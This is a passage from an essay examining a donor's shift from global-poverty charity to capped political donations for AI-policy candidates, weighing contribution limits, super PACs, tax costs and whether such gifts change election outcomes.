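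He referred readers to "Ozy, Lincoln, and Scott" for the rest of the case. Ozy is the blogger Ozy Brennan, who also recommends candidates who would protect American democracy and restore foreign aid. Brennan's *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)*, an update of the earlier list, calculates that giving the legal maximum to every recommended candidate would cost $64,000. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies more than half of the movement's funding, could legally give those candidates no more than that. But $64,000 is also about what an American in the top 1 percent of earners would give under a 10 percent pledge, so the donors whom the law favours are still rich, though less so than billionaires.

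Brennan adds a reason for funding candidates who are sure to win. Parties expect their members of Congress to raise "dues" for colleagues in closer races, and those who raise more have a better chance of leading a committee. The dues come out of hard money, so a gift to Scott Wiener could increase his influence in Congress even if he would have won without it.

In *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might think*, a forum writer named Lincoln tried to estimate how much different kinds of money differ in value. The post starts from a donation to a charity that works on policy and multiplies its value at each step.

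| Change | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The donor pays tax on the money first | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| It goes to a 501(c)(4) group, which can lobby freely | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| It goes to a PAC instead, which can campaign | 2 | 2.25 |
| It goes to the candidate, who pays less for advertising | 2 | 4.5 |
| The donor gives early | 3 | 13.5 |

On these guesses, $1,000 of income given early to a campaign achieves as much politically as $13,500 given to a charity. Because the guesses are multiplied together, small errors in each can change the total a lot. If each of the last four multipliers were 1.2, the total would be only about 1.6. Lincoln also compares only ways of pursuing political goals, so even a total of 13.5 would not show that giving to a candidate is better than giving to buy bednets.

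"Scott" is most probably Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. His *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, published on the day Bores announced his campaign, attributes much of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC's strength to supporters who are fairly numerous, fairly well-off and very committed. He thought effective altruists could copy AIPAC. If a thousand of them gave $7,000 each, they would give $7 million in hard money, about as much as anyone can raise for a cause.

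### Ways around the caps

The limit makes a billionaire's influence more expensive but doesn't remove it, because rich donors can give to super PACs instead. Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million this way helping Micah Lasher beat Bores. Lincoln thinks campaign money is worth two to three times as much as PAC money. At that rate, Bloomberg's gift was worth between $3.3 million and $5 million in campaign money, and matching it would have taken about 950 to 1,430 people giving $3,500 each.

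Large super PAC donors may also gain a politician's gratitude. Wertheimer (2026), in *Wertheimer Political Report, June 11, 2026*, discusses a fundraiser for President Trump's super PAC that cost $1 million a head. He writes that the late judge Richard Posner saw little practical difference between super PAC gifts and direct ones in terms of corruption. Wertheimer's organisation campaigns for stricter limits.

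The law also does not limit how many candidates one person may support. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analyzed FEC data and found that Anthropic employees had given campaigns more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. Three of them gave about a third of that, and the largest donor gave more than $146,000. The total was an eighth of Alexander's $7 million and far below the $25 million that AI super PACs had put into races by then.

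Candidates still prefer hard money. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates put a fully funded campaign ahead of outside help. They control what their own campaigns say, whereas a clumsy advertisement by an outside group can hurt the candidate it was meant to help. Kaufman's advantage over richer donors is therefore greatest when a campaign is new and short of money, and it shrinks once super PACs start spending.

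### What the gift costs and whether it works

Because campaign gifts are not tax-deductible, a donor who pays Lincoln's assumed tax rate of 25 percent has to earn $9,333 to give a candidate $7,000, but could give a charity the full $9,333. That difference is modest compared with the uncertainty about what the gift achieves. It is much larger for an Anthropic employee with the three-for-one match, whose $7,000 in shares would become $28,000 for charity. Kaufman has no such match, so he gives up less by supporting candidates than many of the people whose money he expects to be tied up.

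A larger gap in the argument is that it doesn't show the money can change the result. If few people can fund something, good opportunities may be left over, but only if funding them makes a difference. Cody Reynolds, who ran in the same race as Flynn, gave his own campaign $2 million, which no cap prevented, and came third. Kaufman's points about caps and charitable accounts explain why few people can give money like his, but he needs separate evidence that it wins votes and that the winner then does some good. He mostly relies on others for that, following the recommendations of Neyman's working group, the Secure AI Project and people in the movement who specialise in politics.

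In the comments on Kaufman's post, Ian Turner doubted that an outsider can tell whether such advisers are any good. He trusts the charity evaluator GiveWell because it publishes its reasoning, and he has checked parts of it himself. Political advisers have opponents, so they must keep some of their best information private. Political operatives would also try to influence any adviser who gained a large following.

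Kaufman answered that evaluation is hard everywhere, and gave the uncertain value of his own job as an example. This is a fair defence of politics compared with other work on catastrophic risks, but a weaker one for a donor who could choose GiveWell, whose work she can check.

A comment Rachel Shu posted three days after Bores lost gave Turner's worry some support. She disclosed that she had written her 2021 post, which first interested Kaufman in small political gifts, as part of a coordinated strategy. The post was meant to prepare readers for an appeal like the one for Flynn, which followed a few months later. For five years readers had taken it for one member's independent opinion. The strategy doesn't make her arguments wrong, and Kaufman had other reasons to give.

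Another commenter pointed out that people throughout history have believed they could do the most good for the world by putting their own group in power. Kaufman replied that he gives to candidates of both parties, though mostly Democrats so far, and that attempts to help the poor have often gone badly too.

### Leaving global poverty behind

Kaufman called his new plan "kind of depressing", though he was glad to have found a way for an independent donor to do more good. He had felt the same when he moved most of his giving from global poverty to catastrophic risk, because each change took him further from the world's poorest people, who would clearly benefit from the money now. One reader agreed and admitted missing the warm feeling that other donations bring.

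According to their records, the couple gave $200,000 to GiveWell's funds in 2021, half of their giving that year. They gave the funds $35,000 in 2023, $16,000 in 2024 and about $10,500 in 2025. At $5,500 per life saved with bednets, the 2021 gift would have saved about 36 children and the 2025 gift about two. Much of the drop comes from Kaufman's lower salary, but their total giving in 2025 could still have saved about 26 children. They spent most of it on AI policy and related work instead, and Kaufman still believes their money will do the most good there.
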